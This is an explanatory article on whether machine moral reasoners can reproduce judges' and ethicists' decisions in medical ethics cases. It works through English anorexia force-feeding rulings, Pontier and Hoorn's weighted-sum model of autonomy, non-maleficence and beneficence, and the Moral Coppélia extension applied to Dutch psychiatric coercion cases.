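# Machine moral reasoning that reproduces judges' decisions in medical ethics cases

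## What does it mean for a machine to match a judge in a medical ethics case?

Machine ethics is a field in which computer scientists and philosophers try to build moral judgement into software, including some programs that deal with medicine. A moral reasoner is a program that takes a description of a dilemma and ranks the possible actions by how right they are. One way to test the ranking is to give the program a dispute that a court has already settled and check whether it ranks the judge's choice first. A Dutch group did this between 2012 and 2014 with a handful of rulings on mental health care, and researchers have since put similar questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The program's agreement rate is the share of cases in which it chooses what the judge chose. This rate is only meaningful if the program's choice and the judge's are properly compared, which is harder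 than it sounds.

### One patient, three rulings

Patricia (a pseudonym given by the court) is an Englishwoman who has had anorexia nervosa since she was about ten. She is also autistic and tends to fight anything that others impose on her. By 2023 she had been admitted to specialist eating disorder units 27 times, and six times staff had held her down and fed her through a tube in the nose, which she called torture. That year a judge, Moor, declared that neither forced feeding nor any other treatment against her wishes was in her best interests, knowing that she might well die as a result. By March 2025 she weighed about 19 kilograms. Her parents and aunt asked the court to lift the ban, and Arbuthnot (2025), in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*, lifted it that July. Arbuthnot thought the harms and benefits were "nearly equal" and decided in favour of trying to save Patricia's life.

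To build a moral reasoner that matches the 2025 ruling, a programmer has to encode the case, which means turning its facts into numbers, rules or factors (fact patterns that count for one side whenever they are present). Age, weight and treatment history are easy to encode. Other facts that influenced the judge are harder. Patricia refused the calories she needed while texting her aunt that she did not want to die. The professional witnesses thought that the illness was driving the refusal. Specialist units were turning her away, some of them because of the ban itself. Whoever encodes facts like these has to decide what to leave out.

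The output must be defined just as carefully. A program that chose "feed her by force" over "respect her refusal" would not match Arbuthnot's decision, though it would seem to. She stressed that nobody had asked her to order forced feeding; she removed an obstacle to it and left the treatment to clinicians. The family had also urged her to postpone any decision until a unit had a bed, an option missing from those two.

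The right answer also changed with time. In September 2025 a private hospital admitted Patricia under the Mental Health Act 1983, the statute on compulsory psychiatric care, and on 1 July 2026 it moved her to tube feeding alone. She went back to court. Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005*, held that the court had no power to decide what was best for her, because the 1983 Act leaves decisions about that treatment to the clinician in charge. In a little over three years, the courts had banned forced feeding, lifted the ban, and then refused to rule, although Patricia had the same illness and much the same objection throughout.

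### The disputes that reach judges

Most hard treatment decisions never come to court. If the family, the doctors and any outside experts agree that ending life-sustaining treatment is in a patient's best interests, English law does not require them to ask a judge. Courts mostly hear disputes, along with some agreed decisions that a hospital would rather not carry out on its own authority.

Many of the disputes concern a refusal of treatment. *Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) recounts a 1994 case in which a psychiatric patient with schizophrenia went to court to stop a hospital from amputating his gangrenous leg. The judge found that he had understood the information, believed it in his own way and reached a clear choice. He therefore kept the right to decide for himself, and nobody had to show that refusing was good for him.

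In compulsory care under the Mental Health Act, by contrast, a clinician can treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient is able to make the decision. English courts count tube feeding for anorexia as treatment of the disorder. The patient can contest the detention before a tribunal, as Patricia did without success in March 2026, or challenge the treatment through judicial review or a human rights claim. A program that simply weighed Patricia's wishes against her health would be answering a question that Peel held was not for the court to decide.

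Confidentiality disputes arise when a doctor or therapist learns something in treatment that bears on another person's safety. A court may then have to decide whether the patient's claim to privacy outweighs the other person's claim to protection. The Dutch simulations included rulings of this type.

Robert Barnor, aged 68, had a series of strokes from April 2025 and never regained consciousness, though his family believed that he squeezed their hands and blinked when they asked. His doctors decided to stop dialysis. A judge refused his daughter permission to bring the matter to court, reasoning that the doctors were no longer offering dialysis and there was nothing left to decide. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Baker (2026), in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust*, held that when family and doctors dispute life-sustaining treatment the decision belongs to the court, although no court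 can compel doctors to give treatment that they consider clinically inappropriate. Barnor died before the next hearing. The case produced an important ruling on procedure, but no court decided what was best for him, so a program has no decision to match on the moral question.

### Capacity and best interests

In England and Wales, these cases usually go to the Court of Protection, a specialist court that Parliament created to decide whether people can make particular decisions for themselves and to decide for them when they cannot.

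Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The court starts by assuming that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove otherwise. Anorexia mainly affects the ability to use or weigh information. A patient can know that starvation kills and still be unable to act on that knowledge. *Problems of Control*, an article on alcohol dependence and anorexia, describes a judge who based a finding of incapacity on a patient's fear of weight gain, which overpowered every other thought.

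Ruck Keene and colleagues reviewed 40 published disputes about capacity from the court's first ten years. The court found that the person lacked capacity in 22, had it in 13, and had it for some issues but not others in the remaining five. For a moral reasoner, capacity is more like a threshold question than a factor to be weighed against others, because outside compulsory psychiatric care, a capable patient's refusal is decisive, however much good the treatment would do. Capacity must also be assessed separately for each decision. In 2023, Patricia was at times capable of running her own court case but, in the judge's view, unable to decide about her treatment, so a single yes-or-no entry for capacity would misdescribe her.

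If the person lacks capacity, others must decide in his or her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define that phrase because, according to the government's notes, the Act has to cover a wide range of decisions. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the person's past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would probably guide the person's choice if he or she had capacity, the chance that capacity will return, and the views of carers and family. The Act's best-interests section does not rank or weight these considerations, so a programmer who wants to add them up has to find the weights elsewhere.

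Lawyers disagree about the most important of them, the patient's own values. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* attacks two influential judgments in which the judges denied that an incapable patient's values could settle the question as a capable patient's would. Patricia's case suggests that even if lawyers resolved this disagreement, it could still be hard to identify the patient's own values. Arbuthnot found that Patricia, who had been ill since the age of ten, had never had values that were separate from the anorexia.

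Ethicists tend to describe the same conflicts in terms of the four principles of biomedical ethics, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in a 1979 textbook. Autonomy is respect for a patient's own choices. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm the patient. Justice concerns the fair treatment of patients and the fair sharing of care. Beauchamp and Childress set no fixed ranking, so when principles conflict, somebody has to weigh them in the particular case.

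All four principles apply in Patricia's case, often on both sides. Beneficence favoured keeping a life-saving treatment available. Non-maleficence counted against restraint, which terrified her, and also against leaving her to starve. Autonomy seems her strongest argument if the choice was her own, but Arbuthnot agreed with the family's barrister that the 2023 ruling had allowed "her anorexia to call the shots". The judge's remark that Patricia should have access to whatever any other anorexic patient could have concerned justice, as perhaps did one unit's closure of three beds in January 2025 to support a plan for her that lasted eight days. But the judge was applying a statute, so anyone who codes the ruling as a victory of beneficence over autonomy is interpreting it, and another coder could interpret it differently.

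### What a judgment contains, and whom it binds

A judgment has findings of fact, an outcome and reasons. Cohen's (2022) short ruling in *A Mental Health NHS Trust v BG & Ors* clearly sets out all three. Cohen found that BG was 19 and had anorexia, severe depression and anxiety, and that staff had fed her by tube under restraint more than a thousand times, with at least four people holding her each time. Cohen declared that she lacked capacity and that it was lawful, and in her best interests, to stop treating her against her wishes and let her go home with palliative care, where she died two months later. Cohen's reasons for the decision were her settled wish, her parents' support and, above all, the experts' agreement that nothing more could help her.

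The reasons matter to anyone encoding such a case. Ten years earlier, the same court had heard the case of E, a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia. Like BG, she had been treated for years without success and pleaded for treatment to stop. Her parents and medical team thought that force-feeding her was not in her best interests. On a checklist, the two cases look much alike, but the judge in E's case ordered treatment. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* recounts that this was partly because the court's expert, Tyrone Glover, thought that something not yet tried might work. Glover was also the independent expert in BG's case, where he advised ending treatment. A program whose input doesn't record whether an untried treatment remains could match one ruling and miss the other, or match both by luck.

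The findings of fact also need some caution, because the judge makes them after hearing the witnesses and deciding whom to believe. In Patricia's case, the family's expert said that nobody had ever tried to feed her up to full weight, and Arbuthnot found this inaccurate. A program that takes its facts from the finished judgment does not have to weigh conflicting evidence, so it can at most match the judge in deciding the case once the facts are settled.

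A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court must or may follow. In England, higher courts bind lower ones on points of law, and since Baker's ruling the judges of the Court of Protection have had to accept that disputes over life-sustaining treatment are theirs to decide. But the outcome for one patient does not determine the outcome for the next. In June 2025 another judge of the same court, McKendrick, ended the use of force to feed a woman with long-standing anorexia. Novak observed the hearing and described it in *No more force (or threat of force) to compel feeding of woman* (2025). About five weeks later, Arbuthnot's ruling reopened the possibility of force for Patricia. Neither judge was defying the other, since best interests depend on the individual.

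A past ruling can also be a poor guide because nobody raised a relevant point at the time. BG was a detained patient, as Patricia was by 2026, and Patricia's barrister cited BG's case to show that the court could make decisions for detained patients. Peel gave the case little weight because nobody in it had argued about the court's power. A file of old judgments would not show that weakness until someone added a note of it.

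The Netherlands has no formal system of binding precedent. Rulings of the Supreme Court and the other highest courts carry great authority, but both lower judges and the highest courts themselves are in principle free to depart from them. A program that matches a Dutch ruling has therefore matched a decision that later Dutch judges may find persuasive but have no formal duty to follow.

### Three possible answer keys

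Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 programs and designs for machine moral reasoning and classified the tests their builders had used. Some builders compared the output with the law, some with the opinions of experts and some with those of lay people. Others offered only a few example scenarios, or no test at all. According to the survey, choosing a test is hard because philosophers still dispute whether moral questions have factual answers that a program's output could be checked against, in the way that an image classifier can be checked on whether a photograph shows a giraffe.

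A judge's ruling on a medical dilemma is attractive to researchers as a standard for machines because it is usually public, comes with reasons, and affects real people. It is also a legal act. The judge can choose only among the orders the law allows and the options doctors are willing to provide, and whether the result is also morally right is a separate question.

A hospital ethics committee is typically a group of clinicians with an ethicist and perhaps a lawyer or a lay member. It gives advice that the treating team can usually decline, and it can take up questions that the law leaves open. But its advice is seldom shared outside the hospital, so a researcher would struggle to collect enough of it. The consensus of ethicists is easier to gather. The researcher writes some cases, asks several ethicists what they would do, and keeps the cases on which they agree. This leaves out the cases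 on which they disagree, where help would be most welcome.

There is no reason to expect these answer keys to agree. In E's case, the judge overrode the people treating her. In Patricia's, Arbuthnot lifted the ban on force-feeding even though the consultant whose judgement Arbuthnot most openly respected thought force-feeding was wrong for her. A committee of treating clinicians might well have advised the opposite in both cases, and a program that agreed with the committee would then have scored zero against the court's decisions.

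### Starting from principles or from cases

Builders of moral reasoners can start in two broad ways, which Tolmeijer and colleagues name using terms from earlier work by Allen, Smit and Wallach. In top-down design, the builder translates principles or rules that people already accept into something a program can apply. This makes the program's behaviour fairly predictable, but the translation can lose or distort what the principle meant. For example, "respect autonomy" has to become a number or a condition, and Patricia's case shows how much of its meaning can be lost as a result.

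In bottom-up design, the program learns a pattern from decided cases and their answers. It needs many consistently labelled cases, or it may learn a rule that nobody intended. For example, all four anorexia rulings fit the absurd rule that force is permitted for patients over 24 and forbidden for younger ones. E was 32 and BG 19, while Patricia was in her early twenties when Moor banned forced feeding and 25 when Arbuthnot reopened it. Hybrid designs combine the approaches, for instance by fixing the principles in advance and learning from cases how much each should count.

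Ethicists used casuistry, or reasoning from settled cases, long before computer programs existed. *Casuistry and Clinical Decision Making* (Rubeis and Steger, 2017) divides the method into three steps. The casuist describes the circumstances of the case in detail, finds a paradigm case in which the same moral issue appears in a simple and uncontroversial form, and then argues by analogy from the paradigm to the case at hand. For a question about assisted dying, the paradigm might be the unprovoked killing of an innocent person, which everyone condemns, and the casuist must decide how closely assisted dying resembles it. Principles count among the circumstances of the case but cannot settle it alone.

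The decision depends largely on the choice of paradigm. The doctors should leave Patricia alone if she resembles the man who refused to lose his leg, but feed her if she resembles an unconscious patient who would want to live. She resembles both in some ways, and the method offers no mechanical way to choose between them.

Rubeis and Steger are also sceptical because casuistry, which casuists liken to clinical practice, resembles diagnosis more than the choice of treatment. An experienced doctor can recognise a new case by its likeness to old ones, at least when the symptoms are typical. To choose a treatment, though, the doctor has to weigh the benefits and risks of the alternatives, and likeness to an earlier patient doesn't settle how to weigh them. A program that retrieves the most similar past ruling and copies its outcome has the same problem. Comparing Patricia's file with E's or BG's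 doesn't settle whether, for her, the danger of death outweighs the trauma of restraint.

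## How can a weighted sum of duties reproduce an ethicist's verdict?

Beauchamp and Childress left the weighing of their principles to whoever faces the case. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), at VU University Amsterdam, gave the principles fixed weights in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* so that a program could weigh them arithmetically. They tested this moral reasoner on six short cases in which a patient refuses treatment, and it ranked the ethicists' answer first in all six. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues later used the same weighted sum for judges' decisions in *Moral Coppélia*.

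The weighted sum could not have matched all six cases without an extra rule, and people had made most of the difficult judgements before the program ran.

### The formula and its weights

The arithmetic came from Silicon Coppélia, an earlier program that Hoorn and Pontier developed with a colleague. It simulates how a robot or virtual character might form feelings about a user and decide what to do. Each of the character's goals has an ambition level from -1 (strongly unwanted) to 1 (strongly wanted). Each possible action has a score for each goal, from -1 if it completely blocks the goal to 1 if it fully serves it. The action's value for a goal is this score multiplied by the goal's ambition level.

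For the moral reasoner, Pontier and Hoorn replaced the character's own goals with three moral ones: autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. They left out justice because the cases they wanted to match were about conflicts between the other three. The morality of an action is then a sum:

Morality(action) = sum over the goals of (how far the action facilitates the goal × the goal's ambition level)

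Autonomy has an ambition level of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52. The program calculates the weighted sum for each option and picks the option with the highest. Pontier and Hoorn regarded this sum as a rough estimate of how much an action adds to everyone's well-being. Tracing every consequence for everyone would take too much computing, so the program uses the three duties instead.

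Pontier and Hoorn ordered the weights according to a rule they described as the consensus in medical ethics, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen had published six years earlier in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause the patient any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Pontier and Hoorn inferred that autonomy matters most, since the other duties matter only when the patient is not fully autonomous. They put non-maleficence above beneficence because any harm can justify a challenge, but a loss of benefit must be large to do so.

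This explains the order of the weights but not their exact values. Pontier and Hoorn gave no reason for choosing 0.74 and 0.52 over, for example, 0.8 and 0.6, which produce the same six answers. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later program whose developers used a learning algorithm to find the weights from example cases instead of setting them by hand.

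### Six refusals of treatment

In all six cases, a health worker has recommended a treatment, an adult patient has refused it, and the worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Nobody proposes to treat the patient by force, so a wrong answer would do much less harm than in Patricia's case, at least when the error is to try again and the patient has to sit through another unwelcome conversation.

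Pontier and Hoorn credited the cases and the right answers to Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989), a philosophy book about deciding for patients who may be unable to decide for themselves.

Two of the patients refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill them. One has an irrational fear of medicines, perhaps because a relative died soon after taking one. The other has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. A third patient has the same kind of beliefs but risks only mild complications. A fourth has a virus that must run its course. He has heard false rumours that a medicine is unsafe, so he refuses it even though it could ease some of his symptoms.

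The fifth patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He is convinced, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The last patient has a very large but harmless growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he believes he is fated to be an outcast, and his doctor thinks depression is causing the refusal.

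The table gives the program's input scores and results. The recalculated column uses the published formula and weights, including the extra rule for fully autonomous patients.

| Refusal | Option | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Published result | Recalculated result | Verdict of ethicists and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | Try again | -0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Try again |
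| | Accept | 0.5 | -1 | -1 | -0.8 | -0.76 | |
| 2. Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | Try again | -0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Accept |
| | Accept | 1 | -1 | -1 | 1.70 | 1.74 | |
| 3. Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | Try again | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Accept |
| | Accept | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 2.37 | 2.37 | |
| 4. Relief of virus symptoms, false rumours | Try again | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | -0.26 | -0.24 | Accept |
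| | Accept | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | |
| 5. Chemotherapy, denial of cancer | Try again | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Try again |
| | Accept | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.13 | -0.13 | |
| 6. Removal of facial growth, probable depression | Try again | -0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Try again |
| | Accept | 0.5 | 0 | -1 | -0.04 | -0.02 | |

For the patient with the irrational fear, trying again goes against his wishes (-0.5) but would probably save his life, which counts fully towards both of the other duties:

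(-0.5 × 1) + (1 × 0.74) + (1 × 0.52) = 0.76

Accepting the refusal follows his wishes, but only earns 0.5 for autonomy because fear is distorting his decision:

(0.5 × 1) + (-1 × 0.74) + (-1 × 0.52) = -0.76

Trying again wins easily, as the ethicists say it should.

For the religious patient, trying again still comes to 0.76. Accepting now earns the full 1 for autonomy, since the ethicists regard a refusal based on long-standing beliefs as fully his own:

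(1 × 1) + (-1 × 0.74) + (-1 × 0.52) = -0.26

The formula therefore favours trying again, which the ethicists consider the wrong answer, so Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that adds 2 to the morality of any action with the maximum score for autonomy. Accepting the refusal then scores 1.74, higher than trying again.

Six of the twelve published results are slightly off. The two errors in the antibiotic cases look like the result of rounding -0.76 to -0.8 and -0.26 to -0.3 before adding 2. Rounding does not explain the errors for the virus and the facial growth. With autonomy fixed at 1, the published figures would require a beneficence weight of 0.48 for the virus and 0.54 for the growth. None of these errors changes a verdict, but the facial growth case is very close. The two options would tie if beneficence had a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.52.

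### Why no set of weights is enough

Pontier and Hoorn showed that their weights gave the wrong answer for the religious patient. A short calculation shows that, without the extra rule, any other weights would also get at least one of the six cases wrong.

Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and let *S* be the sum of the weights of non-maleficence and beneficence. Only the sum matters here, because the two duties have equal scores in each case the proof needs.

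For the religious patient who needs the life-saving antibiotic, accepting must beat trying again:

*a* - *S* > -0.5*a* + *S*, so *S* < 0.75*a*

For the cancer patient, trying again must beat accepting:

-0.5*a* + 0.5*S* > 0.5*a* - 0.5*S*, so *S* > *a*

If *a* is positive, *S* cannot be both less than 0.75*a* and greater than *a*. If *a* is zero or negative, which would be an odd choice of weight for autonomy, the requirement that *S* be greater than 0.5*a* for the patient with the irrational fear contradicts the condition for the religious patient.

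For the cancer patient, the options differ by 1 point on autonomy (0.5 against -0.5), and the ethicists think the harm and lost benefit outweigh this. For the religious patient, the harm and lost benefit are twice as large, but the autonomy gap is only 1.5 times as large (1 against -0.5). A weighted sum that favours trying again with the cancer patient must therefore favour it even more strongly with the religious patient. The ethicists reach the opposite conclusion about the religious patient because they treat full autonomy as different in kind from partial autonomy. Once the decision is fully the patient's own, they no longer count the harm as a reason to challenge it.

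Anderson and colleagues had already stated that linear weights cannot capture how duties relate to one another. They worked with what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which a person should try to meet but which a stronger obligation can override. Under their rule about refusals, harm and lost benefit count only if the patient is less than fully autonomous. A weighted sum cannot make some terms count only when another term has a certain value. The religious patient and the cancer patient were both among their examples, so the proof supports their claim on their own data.

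However, the proof depends on the scale. Since autonomy has a weight of 1, adding 2 for full autonomy is the same as scoring it 3 instead of 1. If Pontier and Hoorn had allowed a score of 3, a plain weighted sum would have matched all six cases. But whoever entered that 3 would have decided in advance that autonomy should win.

They also played down the rule by noting that only one of their six cases needed it, but that count partly reflects which cases they tested. On the Andersons' scale, a refusal of this kind can take 18 forms, because the patient can be fully or partly autonomous, the harm can be absent, moderate or severe, and the lost benefit can be absent, moderate or large. With Pontier and Hoorn's weights, the sum alone contradicts the Andersons' rule in three of the nine forms with a fully autonomous patient, and only one of those three was in the test.

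With the extra rule, the program's verdict matches the Andersons' in 17 of the 18 forms. The exception is a partly autonomous patient who faces moderate harm but no loss of benefit. Suppose someone who believes a false rumour refuses a tablet that would prevent a moderate injury and do no other good. The Andersons' rule calls for trying again, since any harm is enough. The program scores trying again at -0.13 and accepting the refusal at 0.13, so it recommends accepting. Correcting this by changing the weights would require giving non-maleficence more weight than autonomy, which would reverse the order that Pontier and Hoorn derived from the same rule. They expected that a working medical adviser might need more rules, to be settled with ethicists and specialists in the field.

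Pontier and Hoorn also argued that the program would have been a plausible model of human moral reasoning even without the added rule, because most lay people might well question a refusal of life-saving medicine and nobody would call them inhuman for it. That may be true, but they had set out to match expert ethicists, as a first step towards machines that behave better than people typically do. They acknowledged that doctors disagree about how to rank these values, and that the ranking can vary with the type of care and the patient, which is a problem for a program with one fixed set of weights.

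### Who supplied the scores

The program receives the judgement of how autonomous a patient is as a number, rather than working it out from a description of him. The life-saving antibiotic cases differ only in the autonomy score for accepting the refusal, which is 0.5 if the reason is an irrational fear and 1 if it is religious belief. That difference triggers the extra rule and reverses the verdict.

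Pontier and Hoorn wrote that they took the scores from Buchanan and Brock, but the numerical scale appears to come from the Andersons, who used whole numbers from -2 to 2. Four of the six cases also appear in the Andersons' article (the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic, the virus, the cancer and the facial growth), and Pontier and Hoorn's scores for these cases are all exactly half of the Andersons'. The Andersons' top score for autonomy means that the health worker follows the patient's wishes and believes that the decision is fully autonomous. Someone has therefore already judged whether the decision is fully autonomous, which is the hardest question in the case, before the program starts.

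The Andersons chose the right answers for four cases by drawing on the views of Buchanan and Brock and of the ethicist on their own team, whose opinions, they wrote, reflected a general consensus. Their program MedEthEx then learned the rule about refusals from those cases. Pontier and Hoorn used that rule to order their weights, then tested the weights on the same four cases and two more. Because the four cases had already been used to develop the rule, they were not held-out tests, and agreement on them was likely from the start.

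Different people could reasonably enter different scores. Pontier and Hoorn quoted a demanding definition, under which a fully autonomous decision must be intentional, based on a sufficient understanding of the situation, and sufficiently free of both outside pressure and inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. They wondered whether the religious patient's decision meets this definition, since a religious leader might be pressuring him. A coder who thought he was under such pressure would enter 0.5 instead of 1, and the program would then recommend trying again, by 0.76 to -0.76.

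The scores for harm and benefit involve similar choices. The cancer patient's early death counts twice, as a harm and as the loss of a longer life. Trying again would score -0.24 if a coder counted the death only as a lost benefit, and -0.13 if the coder counted it only as a harm. In either case, the program would recommend accepting his refusal, so it agrees with the ethicists only because the same few months count as both. But for the man with the facial growth, the damage to his career and social life counts only as a lost benefit.

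Buchanan and Brock's own theory raises a further difficulty. They treat competence, much like capacity in English law, as a threshold that a patient either meets or does not. The extra rule has a similar effect, since a patient who scores 1 for autonomy gets the bonus and one who scores 0.95 does not. But according to Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on the book, Buchanan and Brock set the threshold higher as the risk of the decision rises, so refusing a life-saving treatment requires more ability than accepting it.

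On that view, nobody can score a patient's autonomy without first considering the danger of refusing treatment. The same person, in the same state of mind, might be competent to refuse a medicine for mild symptoms but not one that would save his life. The formula treats autonomy and harm as separate inputs, so whoever scores autonomy has to allow for the harm beforehand.

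## How did the system come to match Dutch judges?

In the six refusals, the most intrusive option was another conversation. Courts that deal with mental health care rule on harsher measures, such as compulsory admission and forced medication. A clinician may defend such a measure by arguing that it restricts a patient's freedom for some weeks but lets him think clearly afterwards. A program with a single score for autonomy cannot record both effects.

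In *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, Pontier and Widdershoven (2013) split the autonomy score into negative autonomy, which is freedom from interference by others, and positive autonomy, which is the ability to make a considered choice. With this change, the program made the same choice as the judge in three Dutch cases from 2008 to 2012.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The distinction goes back to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who in 1958 contrasted negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others, with positive freedom, the freedom to direct one's own life. Widdershoven, Berghmans and Molewijk objected in *Autonomy in psychiatry* that psychiatric care had taken up only negative freedom. If respecting autonomy means only not interfering, a psychiatrist who leaves a confused patient alone has done all that respect requires.

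Pontier and colleagues distinguish positive autonomy from beneficence. The two often overlap, because people who think carefully about their health often choose the healthier option. But in their example, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion after careful thought has high positive autonomy, even though she may die as a result.

The model breaks each kind of autonomy into three variables, which run from 0 to 1:

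Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Negative autonomy = (weight × privacy) + (weight × mental integrity) + (weight × physical integrity)

Positive autonomy is a product of three factors because none can replace another, so a zero for any of them makes the whole product zero. Someone who reasons well but knows nothing about the consequences of a decision can't make a considered choice, and neither can someone who has all the information but cannot understand it. The top line is a product for the same reason. To be autonomous, a person must be able to deliberate and must also be free to make their own decisions.

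Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy because a loss in one can leave the others intact. A patient whose file is read by a stranger loses some privacy but still decides what happens to her body. With equal weights, a complete loss of privacy alone would leave negative autonomy at 0.67, whereas multiplying the parts would reduce it to zero. However, even a patient strapped to a bed would keep 0.67 if her privacy and mental integrity were untouched. A larger weight for physical integrity would lower that figure, but Pontier and colleagues give no values for the three weights.

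Multiplying the variables makes scores fall quickly. A patient with 0.8 on all six has an autonomy of only 0.41 (if the three weights add up to 1). The earlier program needed a bonus of 2 for full autonomy to get the religious patient's case right. Under the new formulas, full autonomy requires a perfect score on every variable, and *Moral Coppélia* does not mention the bonus. Without the bonus, accepting the religious patient's refusal would lose to trying again by more than before. Accepting the refusal could score at most -0.26, as in the old calculation, while trying again would score at least 1.26, because autonomy can no longer fall below zero.

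Using the product also means that any loss of negative autonomy is multiplied by the patient's positive autonomy. Suppose a forced admission lowers negative autonomy from 0.9 to 0.4. Autonomy then falls by 0.4 for a patient whose positive autonomy is 0.8, but by only 0.05 for one whose positive autonomy is 0.1. The system therefore gives coercion the least weight when patients are thinking least clearly, and no weight when they completely lack any one of the three abilities.

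The program could still count hurting or frightening them as a harm, but only under non-maleficence. A coder who accepted the English judges' view that Patricia could not decide about her treatment would have to give her a low score for positive autonomy, so her years of resistance to the feeding tube would hardly count under autonomy.

### Three rulings

The first ruling concerned assertive outreach, in which care workers keep seeking out a patient who avoids them to try to prevent a crisis. The judge accepted it as a way to avoid judicial coercion. In the model's terms, outreach somewhat reduces the patient's privacy and perhaps mental integrity. Forced admission would also reduce physical integrity, while doing nothing would reduce none of the three but leave the illness untreated.

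The second case was about who should receive information about an adult patient. The judge decided that the care providers should be informed but not the parents. An example with invented numbers shows how the model can distinguish these options. In this example, the three weights are equal, positive autonomy is 0.5, and both kinds of integrity are 1. If telling only the care providers lowers privacy to 0.7, autonomy is 0.45. If telling the parents too lowers privacy to 0.4, autonomy is 0.40.

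Excluding the parents then scores 0.05 higher than involving them. A coder who thought involving them would help the patient a little, by 0.1 on the beneficence scale, would add 0.052 to that option's score and reverse the verdict.

The third patient was dependent on alcohol and had signed a self-binding declaration, a document in which a person agrees in advance to compulsory admission and treatment if the illness returns. The judge allowed the coercion.

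In such cases, Pontier and colleagues write, long-term positive autonomy sometimes outweighed short-term negative autonomy, and coercion then seemed justified. *Moral Coppélia* reports that the program agreed with the judges but gives no scores for any option in the three rulings, so readers can't tell whether it chose the judge's option by a wide margin or by a few hundredths, as with the man who had the facial growth.

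In both the outreach and confidentiality cases, the judges chose a middle course between doing nothing and taking the most intrusive step. Anyone who encodes such a case from the finished judgment already knows to list that middle course as an option.

### When should the program measure autonomy?

The alcohol case depends on weighing a present loss against a later gain. In an invented example, a man who drinks heavily knows quite well what alcohol is doing to him, but it has dulled his thinking, and he rarely reflects on what he wants. Nobody interferes with him much. A court could order six weeks of detoxification, which would sharply reduce his negative autonomy (his freedom from interference) but might restore his judgement.

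| Situation | Information | Cognitive functioning | Reflection | Negative autonomy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without coercion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.065 |
| During coercion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.029 |
| After recovery | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.353 |

During the six weeks, coercion cuts his autonomy by more than half. After he recovers, his autonomy is more than five times what it would have been without treatment, so whether coercion helps or harms his autonomy depends on when someone measures it.

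For each option, the program estimates how the six variables will change and calculates the resulting autonomy, but its formulas have no term for time, so they do not specify whether the result applies tomorrow or next year. Pontier and colleagues clearly had the later date in mind for some cases, since they defend restricting a patient's freedom during rehabilitation to improve the patient's thinking in the future. The choice of date has to enter the program through the scores. Two coders using the same formulas and facts can therefore reach opposite results if one scores the admission itself and the other scores the patient's life afterwards.

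One possible repair is to add up autonomy week by week. Coercion subtracts 0.036 from the man's total each week, or 0.216 over six weeks. Recovery adds 0.288 a week, so he makes up the loss in about five days.

That is suspiciously quick. If the treatment works for only one patient in ten and leaves the others unchanged, the average gain is 0.0288 a week, which still makes up for the loss from coercion in seven and a half weeks. By this measure, a court could justify forcing treatment on ten people to help one of them, as long as it counted the gains over about two months after discharge. The formula is so permissive because the man had little positive autonomy to begin with, so coercion took little away. It would protect a clear-headed drinker much better, since he would lose more through coercion and have little to regain.

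Even if only the treatment period is considered, a small difference in harm can offset the man's loss of autonomy, because autonomy is only one part of the moral sum. His loss during treatment is 0.036, and non-maleficence has a weight of 0.74. If the coder judges forced detoxification to be less harmful than continued drinking by 0.05 on the scale, that difference contributes 0.037, and the two sides are about equal.

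### What the patient had signed

Dutch law at the time determined the choice of date, rather than leaving it to the scorer. The statute on compulsory psychiatric care, the *Wet Bopz*, had separate rules for self-binding, in force from 2008.

The law normally allowed compulsory admission only if a mental disorder made the patient dangerous and nothing short of admission could avert the danger. Forced treatment required serious danger. In a memorandum to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen in psychiatrische ziekenhuizen (zelfbinding)* (2002), the government explained that people with recurrent illnesses therefore had to deteriorate until they were dangerous before anyone could step in, and that many later regarded the delay as a missed chance. Some carried a crisis card listing the help they wanted, but they could withdraw their agreement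 at any time, including when they most needed the help.

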